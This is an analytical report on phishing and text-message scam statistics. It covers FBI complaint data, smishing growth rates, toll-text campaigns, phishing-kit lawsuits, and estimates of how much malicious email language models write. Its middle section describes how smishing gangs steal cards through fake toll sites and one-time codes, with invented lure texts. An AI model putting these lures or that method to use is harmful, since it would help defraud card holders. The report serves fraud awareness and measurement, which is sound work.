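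AI-related phishing complaints had an average loss of about $12,800, compared with about $1,100 for other phishing complaints. AI may make phishing more lucrative, but the gap could also arise because people with larger losses are more likely to mention AI. Someone who has lost $50,000 has more reason than someone who lost nothing to write a long account and look into how the fraud worked. A few very large losses could also raise the average. Only 135 BEC complaints were labeled AI-related, and a single $6 million theft, like the one a city government in Oregon reported in 2025, would account for a fifth of their total losses.

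Since IC3 did not use the AI label before 2025, there is no way to tell whether AI-related losses rose or fell that year. The 2026 figures will allow the first comparison, though an imperfect one. If more people have heard of AI fraud by then, more of them will mention AI in their complaints, and reported AI-related losses will rise even if criminals change nothing.

### Complaints without a crime type

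The FBI's tables by crime type don't add up to its headline totals. For 2025, the 26 crime types total 768,452 complaints, but IC3 received 1,008,597, so about 240,000 complaints, or 24 percent, are missing from the table. The most likely reason is that analysts review complaints only "as appropriate" and never assign some of them a crime type. The "other" category can't explain the gap because the table already includes it.

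The losses in the table add up to $20.295 billion of the $20.877 billion total, so the missing quarter of the complaints accounts for less than 3 percent of the losses, or about $2,400 per complaint. One would expect this if analysts concentrate on complaints with large losses.

By the same calculation, 24 percent of complaints had no crime type in 2024 and 21 percent in 2023, so the gap can't explain the changes in the phishing figures. It does mean that 191,561 is a minimum count of phishing complaints. If phishing were as common among the complaints with no crime type as among the others, there would be about 60,000 more. It could be more common, because analysts have little reason to look closely at a report of a suspicious email from someone who lost nothing.

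The gap is larger for AI-related complaints. The crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, while the headline totals are 22,364 complaints and $893.3 million. About 40% of AI-related complaints are missing from the table, and nobody outside the FBI can tell which crimes they involved. The 803 phishing and 135 BEC complaints are therefore minimums even for the number of people who reported those crimes and mentioned AI.

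The two totals should match, because under the FBI's own rules a complaint can get a descriptor only after it has a crime type. Other figures suggest that the headline total includes complaints without a crime type. For complaints with both the AI and the cryptocurrency labels, the AI table lists 7,623 complaints and $658.7 million in losses, while the cryptocurrency tables list 8,712 complaints and $741.6 million. The smaller numbers appear beside the incomplete list of crime types, which would make sense if that table covers only complaints that have one. Whatever the explanation, both numbers used to calculate a share should come from the same kind of table. The 803 phishing complaints are 6 percent of the AI-related complaints with a known crime type, but dividing them by the headline total of 22,364 gives only 3.6 percent.

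### The average loss

The FBI gives an average loss of $20,699 for 2025, which is the total divided by the number of complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. In 2024, only 256,256 of the 859,532 complaints, about 30 percent, included an actual loss. The published average that year was $19,372, but the average among people who had lost money was about $65,000.

Neither number describes a typical victim. Most complainants lost nothing, and a small group lost large sums. In 2025, 18,589 people whose complaints mentioned cryptocurrency lost more than $100,000 each. About 6 percent of complainants over 60 (12,444 people) lost that much. The FBI doesn't publish a median, which would be more useful for judging what an ordinary fraud costs.

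A few large cases can also dominate a year's figures for a whole crime type. In March 2023 a construction company in New York reported losing $50 million to BEC, though IC3 got banks to freeze most of the money. Reported losses from all phishing/spoofing complaints that year came to $18.7 million. If an analyst had filed the company's complaint under phishing, that category's reported losses could have almost quadrupled.

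### Victims who never complain

The FBI's reports depend on victims coming forward, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number never do. In one of the few cases where the FBI could check, it got inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and found that only about 20 percent of the gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hive attacked organisations, and the rate for individuals could be lower, because organisations may have lawyers and insurers to advise them, or higher, because organisations have reputations to protect.

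An investigation in Knoxville, Tennessee, suggests that complaints may undercount victims when each loses little. It began with 50 complaints to IC3 about criminals who convinced people that their computers had a virus. The FBI identified more than 14,000 victims, who had lost over $4 million, or roughly $300 each. The case doesn't give a reporting rate, because other victims may have complained after the first 50.

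Some victims don't file complaints because they don't know they are being scammed. In 2025 the FBI used IC3 data to find and warn 3,780 people who were putting money into cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent of them were unaware of the scam. In 2024, 76 percent of the 4,323 people it warned were unaware. The count of investment scam victims is therefore probably missing many people at any given time, even though these scams already rank first in losses.

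The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports, and its total for reported investment fraud losses is close to the FBI's. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gives the FTC's 2025 figure as $7.9 billion, about 9 percent below the FBI's $8.65 billion. Investment fraud is the largest category in both sets of data. The similar totals are reassuring about the order of magnitude, but the same person can report to both agencies, so adding the totals could count some losses twice. Both totals also share the main weakness of depending on people to report their losses.

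Under-reporting can distort trends as well as totals, because people have more reason to report a large loss than a small one. If language models mainly help criminals take $300 each from far more people, as the gang in the Knoxville case did without them, most of the losses would never be reported to IC3. The FBI is much more likely to learn of the losses if models help criminals take $100,000 each from a few people, though it may file those complaints under investment fraud or BEC.

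## How text-message phishing works and how fast it has grown

Smishing has the same aim as email phishing, but a text often goes straight to the phone, whereas an email has to get past the filters of companies such as Google and Microsoft. Crane Authentication, which supplies the APWG's smishing data, has reported growth in text and phone scams for years. However, it publishes percentages without counts, so its figures show that smishing is rising but not how much of it there is.

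### From phone number to stolen card

Phone numbers are easier for smishing gangs to get than email addresses. US numbers have ten digits, so a program can generate millions of plausible ones without a stolen list. Many will be out of service, but a failed text costs almost nothing.

Sending the messages is harder. A gang can run racks of phones or SIM cards, or buy capacity from a bulk-messaging service. Many gangs now use iMessage or RCS, the internet-based successors to SMS on iPhones and Android phones. Both can encrypt a message between sender and recipient, which stops the phone company from reading and filtering it.

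The lure is short. An invented example:

> Toll Services: you have an unpaid balance of $6.99. Pay by Friday to avoid a late fee and suspension of your registration.

Common phishing texts claim that a courier can't deliver a parcel or that a bank has noticed a suspicious payment, and they include a link. Some also ask the recipient to reply "Y" and reopen the message, because iPhones disable links from unknown senders until the user replies.

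The link leads to a fake website, usually built from a phishing kit. The gang rents the kit, picks a template that imitates a toll operator or courier, and attaches a cheap domain name. The victim sees a familiar logo and a small bill, and types in their name, address and card number.

The $6.99 is a pretext for getting the card number. The security journalist Brian Krebs has described how gangs using Chinese-made kits try to add the card to a phone wallet on a device they control, which prompts the victim's bank to text the victim a one-time code. The fake site then asks for that code, supposedly to confirm the payment. If the victim enters it, the gang can use the card from its own phone in shops, sometimes weeks later.

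### The road-toll wave

In April 2024 the FBI warned about texts that claimed to come from road-toll services, after receiving more than 2,000 complaints in about a month. By the end of the year it had received 59,271. NBC Connecticut reports 58,271 complaints but the same losses, so one of the two counts is probably a typo.

Reported losses came to about two dollars per toll complaint. CyberScoop lists the toll texts alongside gold courier scams, in which criminals persuade someone to give gold or cash to a courier. The FBI received only 525 complaints about those scams in 2024, but the losses were $219 million. Most people who complained about a toll text had probably recognised it as a scam. Others may have complained before the criminals used their card, or had a bank that refunded them. The number of toll complaints is therefore a reasonable sign of how widely the texts spread but a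 poor measure of what the gangs earned.

If IC3 filed every toll-scam complaint under phishing/spoofing, that one campaign accounted for 31 percent of the category's complaints in 2024.

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2024* (2025) attributes the wave of toll-road texts to "Chinese phishers" and an upgraded phishing kit sold in China, which made it easy to send the texts and set up sites imitating toll operators in several US states. The senders mostly texted random numbers. Some texts went to people who never use toll roads, or named an operator in the wrong state. The report reproduces a text from February 2025 that appeared to come from a phone number in the Philippines.

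NBC Connecticut links at least some of the toll scams to a Chinese-speaking criminal syndicate. That fits the APWG's account, but knowing where a phishing kit came from isn't enough to identify everyone who uses it, because a seller in China can rent the same software to gangs in several countries.

The fake sites used cheap domain names ending in .top, .cyou and .xin. A Chinese company runs the registry of .top names. In July 2024 ICANN, the organisation that oversees the world's domain names, sent the company a breach letter for failing to meet its rules on handling abuse reports. ICANN still listed the case as unresolved in March 2025. Many of the fake sites' names were registered through Dominet, a Hong Kong registrar that had also received a breach letter, for not investigating complaints.

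The FTC (2026) recorded a 40 percent rise in reports of scammers posing as government bodies in 2025 and attributed it partly to messages about overdue tolls. Crane also saw scammers imitate parking-meter systems, bridge tolls and public utilities, which suggests that they were reusing the same lure, a small unpaid bill, under new names.

### Crane's growth rates

The longest data series on smishing comes from Crane, which was called OpSec Security until 2025. The table shows the quarterly growth rates it reported, each relative to the previous quarter, starting with APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2024* (2024).

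| Quarter | Smishing | Vishing |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | more than 30% (both combined) | |
| Q2 2024 | up, no figure | up, no figure |
| Q3 2024 | more than 22% | more than 28% |
| Q4 2024 | no figure | generally up, no figure |
| Q1 2025 | up, no figure (both combined) | |
| Q2 2025 | up, "similar to Q1" (both combined) | |
| Q3 2025 | nearly 35% | up, no figure |
| Q4 2025 | 30% to 40% | no figure |
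| Q1 2026 | 15% (both combined) | |
| Q2 2026 | 40% | 20% |

Several quarters have no figure for smishing, and others combine texts with calls, which makes the growth of smishing hard to measure. The 15 percent growth reported for early 2026 covers both. If texts and calls were equally common, it could mean that smishing was still growing by 30 percent and vishing hadn't grown at all. It could also mean that growth in smishing had slowed to 15 percent and vishing had grown at the same rate.

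If smishing did grow by 15 percent in that quarter, compounding the last four rates gives about three times as many detections in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. These percentages don't show how many scam texts Crane detected. The number could have risen from 10,000 to 30,000, or from 10 million to 30 million.

Volume is even harder to estimate from the company's older statements. In early 2024, it said it had seen a strong increase in phone-based fraud for 15 consecutive quarters. That would be about a fourfold rise at 10 percent growth a quarter and a fiftyfold rise at 30 percent.

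The rates also measure detections, which depend on how thoroughly the company looks for fraud. Crane uses a honeypot, a set of decoys that attract scam messages. The APWG reported that Matthew Harris, who manages Crane's fraud products, attributed the 35 percent increase in the third quarter of 2025 partly to improvements in that system. For example, a company with 1,000 decoy phone numbers might receive 500 scam texts in one quarter, then add 350 numbers and receive 675 texts in the next. Its detections would rise by 35 percent, even though the average phone received as many scam texts as before. Crane had also introduced new detection tools in late 2024 and expected them to find more fraud, especially by text.

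In the first quarter of 2024, phone numbers made up more than 20 percent of the "fraud assets" OpSec identified, a total that also includes phishing links and scammers' email accounts. The APWG noted that such phone numbers had barely appeared a few years earlier. But their share can rise simply because the other assets decline, and a number that sends a million texts counts the same as one that makes a single call.

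I think the upward trend is still credible, because growth has continued over many quarters and both complaints to the FBI about toll scams and reports to the FTC also point to growth. Crane's rates are much weaker evidence of how fast scam texts to the average person are increasing.

### Counts that have a base

People reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, according to the FTC. That was about five times the 2020 total, although the number of reports had declined. Reported losses nearly quadrupled from 2020 to 2022, reaching $330 million, and almost all of that growth came before ChatGPT was released. They rose by about 42 percent over the next two years. The FBI's total losses and the APWG's website counts also grew faster before language models became widely available.

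The FTC's figure covers more than what the APWG calls smishing, including fake job offers and "wrong number" texts, where a stranger starts a friendly conversation that ends in an investment scam. These scams can cost a victim far more than a stolen card, so they could account for much of the rise in losses even if the number of toll and parcel texts had stayed the same.

Scamwatch, the reporting service of Australia's competition regulator, received 79,835 reports of scam texts in 2022 and 109,621 in 2023, a rise of 37 percent. Crane has reported growth of that size in a single quarter. The two sources cover different places and periods, but the gap is a reason not to treat Crane's rates as a measure of what ordinary phone users experience. Losses from text scams reported to Scamwatch did not rise in step with the number of reports, and stayed below 30 million Australian dollars in both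 years.

None of these organisations counts the texts that gangs send. Phone companies could count the texts they block, but that total would also rise when filters improve, and it would leave out encrypted messages that the companies can't read.

### Action against the kit sellers

Shutting down one gang leaves the others working, so a seller who supplies hundreds of gangs is an obvious target. On November 12, 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed people in federal court in New York, accusing them of running a phishing kit called Lighthouse. Google said criminals had used the kit against more than a million victims in over 120 countries, and that its templates included fake sign-in pages with Google's branding.

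According to Google's complaint, developers supplied the kit, data brokers supplied lists of phone numbers, spammers sent the texts, and another group used the stolen cards. A newcomer could buy each part of the fraud without knowing how to do any of it.

Estimates of what such groups steal are very uncertain. The security company SecAlliance estimated that Chinese-speaking smishing groups may have compromised between 12.7 million and 115 million US payment cards from July 2023 to October 2024. Even if the lower figure is right, the FBI's toll complaints leave out nearly all the thefts.

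A US court has little power over defendants who are probably in China, but a lawsuit can help Google get servers, domain names and accounts shut down. Google announced that Lighthouse had closed the day after it filed the suit. In December it sued over another kit, Darcula, which criminals had used for parcel and toll scams.

The suits against Lighthouse and Darcula did not stop smishing. Crane's combined growth rate of 15 percent for the first quarter of 2026 is the lowest in the table, which could equally reflect gangs looking for a new supplier or a quiet quarter for calls. In the following quarter smishing grew by 40 percent, as fast as in any quarter for which Crane has published a rate. A gang that loses one kit can rent another, but the suits may have delayed some gangs, and growth might have been faster without the suits.

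The domain-name system is another place to intervene. A campaign constantly needs new web addresses because browsers and phone companies block the old ones. Phishing fell after Freenom stopped giving away free domains, but toll-scam gangs could still buy cheap domains with other endings. ICANN sent a letter to the .top registry, but the problem had not been solved eight months later.

### What generated text adds

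Language models can help smishing gangs with several tasks, the simplest of which is translation. People who write phishing kits in Chinese need lures and web pages in English, Spanish or Norwegian, and a model can produce them at almost no cost.

As with email, models can also vary a lure's wording to get past filters. This helps more with ordinary SMS than with encrypted iMessage or RCS texts, which phone companies can't read.

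Kits have started to include AI features for the websites too. In April 2025 the security company Netcraft reported that Darcula had added generative AI, which lets customers who can't program create a form and translate it for victims in another country. This should make it easier to imitate small organisations that have no template, such as a city's parking service. But Darcula could already copy a company's real website from its address. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2024* (2024), scammers were already imitating local utilities and parking systems by that quarter.

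The last task is to keep the conversation going after someone answers a fake job offer or a "wrong number" text. OpenAI has caught scammers using ChatGPT to do this.

In a December 2025 APWG press release, secretary general Peter Cassidy said that kits and AI let gangs run campaigns more efficiently across different media. He warned of a larger change to come, "mass customization", in which automated attacks are tailored as closely as handmade spear phishing. He called this the step that "we need to monitor now", but the release included no figures on how often it happens.

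The wave of toll texts is poor evidence that language models are already driving the growth of text-message phishing. Gangs sent the texts to random numbers, included no personal details and sometimes named the wrong state. One person could write the message in a minute and reuse it for months. Better writing would add little to a text about an unpaid $6.99 toll, because victims respond to the small amount, the deadline and the chance that the bill is real. Doubling the number of phones that send the text, by contrast, should roughly double the number of people who see it.

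The timing also favours sending capacity and kits as the explanation. OpSec saw smishing and vishing take off in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Harris attributed the shift to scammers looking for a better return, because email filters had improved while calls and texts were barely filtered. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2024* (2024) adds that banks had begun to require one-time codes, so a stolen password was no longer enough. Criminals who contacted victims by phone could ask for the code as well.

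The Darcula phishing kit was evidently effective before it had any of the AI features that Netcraft described. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the security company Mnemonic found that its users had collected about 884,000 cards from 13 million clicks in seven months of 2023 and 2024, or roughly one card for every 15 clicks. Some users may still have written or translated their texts with a chatbot.

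Language models may still have contributed to the growth. Cheap translation may have brought in gangs that couldn't otherwise have worked in English, and those gangs would show up in the data only as more texts. Growth rates can't separate this effect from other causes. That would require comparing the languages, variety of wording and response rates of a large sample of scam texts from before and after 2022.

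### Phone calls and impersonated officials

In vishing, unlike in toll-text scams, the victim talks to somebody. Crane reported that vishing calls reached new highs in the second quarter of 2026, but its percentages for vishing, like those for texts, lack a base figure.

Some phone-based phishing, or vishing, starts with an email. In early 2024, the most common form OpSec saw was a "hybrid" scam, in which the victim receives a fake receipt for a few hundred dollars and a number to call to dispute it. The scammer who answers asks for financial details or persuades the victim to send money. Fortra said it had rarely seen this scam before 2023, but it made up 5.6 percent of the cases Fortra handled in the first quarter of 2024 and 4.9 percent in the second. Norton was the brand criminals used most often in the emails.

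Companies also face phishing by phone call. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes cases handled from July to September by Cisco Talos, a security group that helps organisations after break-ins. Several attackers phoned employees, posed as the IT help desk, and persuaded them to allow remote access through legitimate software. Attackers got in through phishing of some kind in slightly over a third of the cases, down from more than half the quarter before. Talos gives no separate figure for calls, and its data covers only organisations that asked it for help.

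A language model could write a caller's script or suggest answers during the call, and voice software could supply the accent or imitate a particular person. Unlike the sender of a toll text, a caller needs to sound convincing for several minutes. But criminals ran help-desk scams with human callers before either tool was good enough to help, so a rise in vishing isn't by itself evidence that criminals are using AI.

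The best-documented use of AI voices in text-message phishing is the impersonation of senior US officials. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in officials' names since April. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials or people they knew. Criminals who gained access to one person's account could use its contacts to target others.

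The FBI updated the warning in December 2025 and said the activity went back to 2023. The criminals posed as White House staff, cabinet-level officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and also contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances. They began by discussing a subject the target knew well, then moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. There they might offer a meeting with the president, ask for a wire transfer, or request a code that would connect the criminals' device to the target's contact list.

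These criminals need a believable voice, knowledge of the target's work and a conversation that stays convincing, so they have far more to gain from a language model or a cloned voice than toll gangs, which send one sentence to millions of strangers. It is harder to judge whether the tools made them more successful, because neither FBI warning includes figures for messages, victims or losses.

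## How much malicious email is machine-written, and what the models do for criminals

The APWG and the FBI don't record whether a person or a model wrote an email, so researchers have to estimate the machine-written share from the emails themselves. The most careful estimate, from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), is that language models wrote at least 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise (BEC) emails in April 2025. The researchers are from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email filters.

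### How the study worked

The researchers used hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Spammers don't disclose how they write, so the researchers had no direct way of knowing which emails came from a model.

The researchers got around part of this problem by using spam sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Few people used language models then, so a person almost certainly wrote any given email. The share of these emails that a detector labels machine-written is therefore roughly its false-positive rate on real spam. A rate measured on student essays or news articles might not apply to spam.

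They also generated a varied set of emails with language models to estimate how many machine-written emails the detectors miss. This test is weaker than the one on early mail, because criminals may use other models or prompts, or edit the results.

Hao and colleagues then ran three detectors over the whole collection. All three showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. The 51 and 14 percent figures come from the detector whose "machine-written" labels were most likely to be right.

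All three detectors found a rise, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one program. The detectors could still share an error if human writing has changed since 2022, since people who read ChatGPT's prose every day may start to write a little like it. The kinds of spam may have changed too. If spammers sent more formal business offers in 2025 than in 2022, a detector that responds to formality would mislabel more human-written emails from 2025.

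### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of emails that a detector flags differs from the share that models wrote, because the detector misses some machine-written emails and wrongly flags some human-written ones. Let *s* be the true machine-written share, *d* the detection rate (the share of machine-written emails the detector flags) and *p* the false-positive rate. The flagged share *f* is then:

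*f* = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

Solving for the true share gives:

*s* = (*f* − *p*) / (*d* − *p*)

In an example with invented numbers, a detector flags 4,600 of 10,000 spam emails, or 46 percent. In tests it flagged 85 percent of machine-written emails and 2 percent of human-written ones. The true share of machine-written emails is therefore (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02), or 53 percent. Models wrote about 5,300 of the emails, and the detector missed about 800 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 94 of the 4,700 that people wrote.

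The detection rate is harder to measure than the false-positive rate. The same 4,600 flags imply a true share of 76 percent if the detector catches only 60 percent of machine-written emails, and 45 percent if it catches all of them. The 45 percent figure is therefore a minimum, provided the false-positive rate is right.

The false-positive rate matters more when few emails are machine-written. Suppose the same detector flags 4 percent of a batch of emails. If its false-positive rate is 2 percent, the true share of machine-written emails is about 2.4 percent. If its false-positive rate is 4 percent, the true share is zero, because human-written emails alone would produce that many flags.

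Short emails are a particular problem. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) explains that emails often contain too little text to analyse, and that the usual signs of a model are long-winded, overly formal prose and certain stock phrases. A BEC scam may open with something like this invented line:

> Are you at your desk? I need a quick favour.

No detector can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote ten words like these. The estimate for BEC may therefore be too low, and some of the gap between 14 and 51 percent may reflect the length of the emails more than how often criminals use models. The formula can correct for this only if researchers measure the detection rate on emails as short as real BEC emails.

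Sublime Security, which sells email protection, quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as machine-written text gets closer to human writing. In the formula, *d* would then fall towards *p*, and small errors in either rate would have large effects on the estimate. Suppose a detector catches only 10 percent of machine-written emails and flags 6 percent of all emails. A false-positive rate of 2 percent would imply that models wrote half of all the emails, while a rate of 4 percent would imply a third. In the first example, the same change would have moved the estimate only from 53 to 52 percent.

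### Polished wording and many versions

The study found that models changed the wording of the emails more than the scams. Barracuda reports in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* that machine-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Lead author Wei Hao told Columbia's engineering school that attackers mainly use AI to write better emails and that their strategies have stayed the same (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

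The finding on formality is partly circular, because Barracuda treats formal prose as a sign of machine writing. The finding on urgency doesn't have this problem and is more informative. Criminals evidently still rely on deadlines and pressure, and don't need a model to do so.

The researchers also found what looked like several versions of the same email. In an invented example, one recipient gets the first of these lines and another gets the second:

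> We have 40 refurbished generators to clear by Friday.

> By Friday, our warehouse needs to sell its last 40 reconditioned generators.

Barracuda compares sending reworded copies of an email to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions of an advert and keeps whichever gets more responses. Wang lists A/B testing among the study's key findings, but the reworded copies are weak evidence for it, because a spammer who only wanted to stop filters from matching the emails to each other would also reword them. To show that criminals test their wording, researchers would need to see them drop the less successful versions in later batches.

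The sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. If a model's wording helps an email get past filters, the machine-written share of undetected emails could be higher than 51 percent. The data is 20 months old at the end of 2026, and the share was still rising when the study ended.

### "Half of all malicious email"

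Spam is largely unsolicited advertising, which may be dishonest but usually isn't an attempt to steal a password. Barracuda estimated spam and BEC separately, and its study gave no estimate for phishing emails that link to fake login pages.

Much of the coverage lost this distinction. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* applies the 51 percent to "all malicious and spam emails". *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, makes the same mistake in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* went further and claimed that AI generates "almost all" junk mail, although the article gives the correct 51 percent.

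The study doesn't support a single figure for all malicious email, because the share written by models depends on the mix of email types. Suppose a company receives 900 spam emails and 100 BEC emails. At the study's rates, models would have written 459 of the spam emails and 14 of the BEC emails, or 47 percent of the total. If the company received 500 of each, the share would be 33 percent. Neither percentage is a good measure of the danger, since BEC emails are the most likely to cost the company a large sum.

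### The industry's estimates

Other published figures range from a few percent to more than 80 percent. The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, says that machine-written text in malicious emails doubled over two years, according to data from one unnamed partner. CIO Dive reported that the doubling took only one year.

KnowBe4's figure is much higher. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of machine-written phishing, cites KnowBe4 for the claim that 82 percent of phishing emails involve language models. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wrote on a page for its October awareness campaign that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80 percent of all observed social engineering by early 2025.

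ITPro's *Email Security at an Inflection Point* (2026), a page promoting a report by the software company Kaseya, reports that 83 percent of phishing emails contain AI-generated content. Kaseya took the figure from other industry research, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026).

Hoxhunt, a Finnish company that trains employees to recognise phishing, reported far lower numbers until late 2025. Its *Phishing Trends Report 2026* puts the machine-written share of reported threats at 1 to 4 percent before December 2025, 56 percent in December and 40 percent in January. Baker and Cartier (2026) explain in the report how Hoxhunt's analysts arrived at these numbers.

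In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), more than one in four organisations worldwide, and 22 percent in the United Kingdom, reported AI-generated attacks. The title describes the UK figure as a share of breaches, which is a different quantity. If 100 organisations had ten breaches each, and 22 of those organisations had exactly one AI-generated breach while the rest had none, then 22 percent of organisations would be affected but only 2.2 percent of breaches would be AI-generated.

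| Publisher and figure | Numerator | Denominator | Method | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues: at least 51% and 14%, April 2025 | Emails with machine-written text | Spam and BEC emails that Barracuda detected | Three detectors, calibrated on mail from before ChatGPT | Barracuda sells email filters; the universities don't |
| Verizon: doubled in two years | Emails with machine-written text | Malicious emails in one partner's data | Unexplained | Verizon sells security services |
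| KnowBe4, cited in *SoK*: 82%, 2025 | Phishing emails that involve language models | Phishing emails | KnowBe4's own analysis, cited without an error rate | KnowBe4 sells training and email security |
| ENISA: more than 80%, early 2025 | AI-supported phishing campaigns | All observed social engineering worldwide | Repeats a reported figure | Public agency running an awareness campaign |
| Kaseya, cited in ITPro: 83%, 2025 | Emails with AI-generated content | Phishing emails | Repeats industry research | Kaseya sells IT and security software |
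| Baker and Cartier: 4%, 56% and 40%, November 2025 to January 2026 | Emails with signs of AI in the message or landing page | Phishing emails that users reported | Analysts looked for visible signs and traces in code | Hoxhunt sells training |
| IBM: more than one in four, 2026 | Organisations that reported AI-generated attacks | Organisations that IBM studied | Organisations' own reports | IBM sells security services |

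### Why the estimates disagree

Three of the numbers may share a source. KnowBe4's 82 percent and ENISA's "more than 80 percent" are from the same period and almost the same size. ENISA may have taken its number from KnowBe4 and changed the denominator from phishing emails to all social engineering, which includes phone calls. KnowBe4 then quoted ENISA's number in *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*, so it may have been citing its own statistic. Kaseya's 83 percent could come from the same source.

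The estimates also differ in what they count as AI. Barracuda's detectors analyze the wording of an email. KnowBe4's *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes other signs, such as emojis and explanatory comments in the code of a phishing page. The code of one page had Chinese comments describing how it kept out automated visitors and an English comment labeling the address where the stolen data went. KnowBe4 concluded that a model wrote the code, which seems likely. But a person could have written the email that led to the page, so an estimate based on signs like these can't be compared with one based on wording.

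Counting emails can also exaggerate how many criminals use AI. If the seller of a phishing kit asks a model to redesign one template, and his customers send 100,000 emails with it, all of those emails can be counted as AI-assisted even though only one person used a model, once.

This could explain Hoxhunt's jump from 4 to 56 percent in one month. Half of all phishers are unlikely to have independently started using AI in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. Baker and Cartier describe emails that looked alike whichever company they imitated, with rounded buttons, emojis and highlighted boxes with a thick left border. Many also had hidden section labels in their code, such as "Main Content". A few widely used templates with these features, sent in bulk over the holidays, could have produced most of the jump. The fall to 40 percent in January also fits a few large campaigns better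 than a lasting change in how criminals work.

Baker and Cartier note that November's sample was smaller than the later ones, though its 4 percent was in line with earlier months. Hoxhunt found these features in only 1 to 4 percent of emails earlier in the year, so people rarely designed emails this way without AI. False positives therefore can't explain most of the 56 percent, unless human designers suddenly adopted the same style.

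The low numbers before December are harder to interpret, because Hoxhunt's method would miss a plain email that a model had written or polished. Martin's note about the slates, for example, has no buttons, boxes or emojis. In April 2025, when Barracuda's detectors attributed 14 percent of BEC emails and 51 percent of spam to models, Hoxhunt found signs of AI in less than 5 percent of reported phishing. Both could be right about their own samples, since Barracuda studied emails its filters had caught, while Hoxhunt studied emails that had got past filters and made an employee suspicious.

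Most of these publishers sell protection against phishing and benefit if customers think the threat has changed, which is a reason to check their methods but doesn't make their numbers wrong. Baker and Cartier contrast Hoxhunt's low figures for most of 2025 with "hyped-up marketing campaigns" in their own industry. Those low figures are more credible because Hoxhunt sells training and had little to gain from reporting that AI-generated phishing was rare. Its 56 percent figure deserves more caution because the company advertises it as a fourteenfold surge.

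Mimecast, an email security company that contributes to the APWG's reports, trained a detector to estimate the share of all email, malicious or not, that models write, and found that this share is also increasing. As honest senders use models more, machine writing becomes weaker evidence of a scam, and a rise among malicious emails may partly reflect criminals using the same office tools as everyone else.

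More than half of spam was already machine-written in April 2025, and the share is probably higher now. We have no estimate of similar quality for phishing emails. The figures above 80 percent are plausible if they include every case where a model helped produce the email or the website, but they are poor evidence that models write more than 80 percent of the messages.

### What criminals ask models to do

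Companies that run language models can see criminals using them in ways that no detector can infer from an email. OpenAI's reports and the FBI's December 2024 warning both emphasised that criminals use the models to translate and to save time in other ways. Google has also reported that hackers try to use its Gemini model in their attacks, according to ITPro.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most systematic numbers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

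Of these 832 users, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware, and 65 percent used it to disguise files or code so that security software wouldn't recognise them. Four in five used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The users relied on Claude less once they were inside a victim's network, and only 54 used it to move from one computer to another.

Occurrences of phishing in the data fell by 8.6 percent between the first and second halves of the period, while requests to find out which accounts exist on a compromised system rose by 8.9 percent. Guru and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, though they say better detection may have contributed.

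These numbers are a poor guide to what ordinary scammers do. Anthropic selected accounts that had broken its rules on cyberattacks and left enough detail to classify. Romance scammers who ask a chatbot to write loving replies to victims probably aren't among them, because romance fraud needs no hacking. Phishing could also have risen elsewhere while it fell among hackers. Criminals may have moved to other models, or may need less help because they can reuse text they generated earlier.

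Verizon used nearly the same data for its 2026 report, so the two analyses shouldn't count as separate confirmation. According to Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 banned accounts from March 2025 to February 2026 and rated fewer than 1 percent of them high or critical risk.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that the median offender asked AI for help with 15 techniques. Most of the malware and tools that offenders built with AI used well-known methods, which a median of 55 existing malware examples already used. Less than 2.5 percent involved techniques with at most one known example. The report describes the main effect of AI as "currently operational", meaning that criminals do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

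Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network in Verizon's data, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Phishing was the way in for 16 percent of breaches in both Verizon's 2025 and 2026 reports, which is some evidence that AI has not made it more successful relative to other methods. But Verizon had data on the way in for about 9,900 breaches in the 2025 report and 19,900 in the 2026 one, so the number that began with phishing roughly doubled. That could be because Verizon's contributors supplied more cases.

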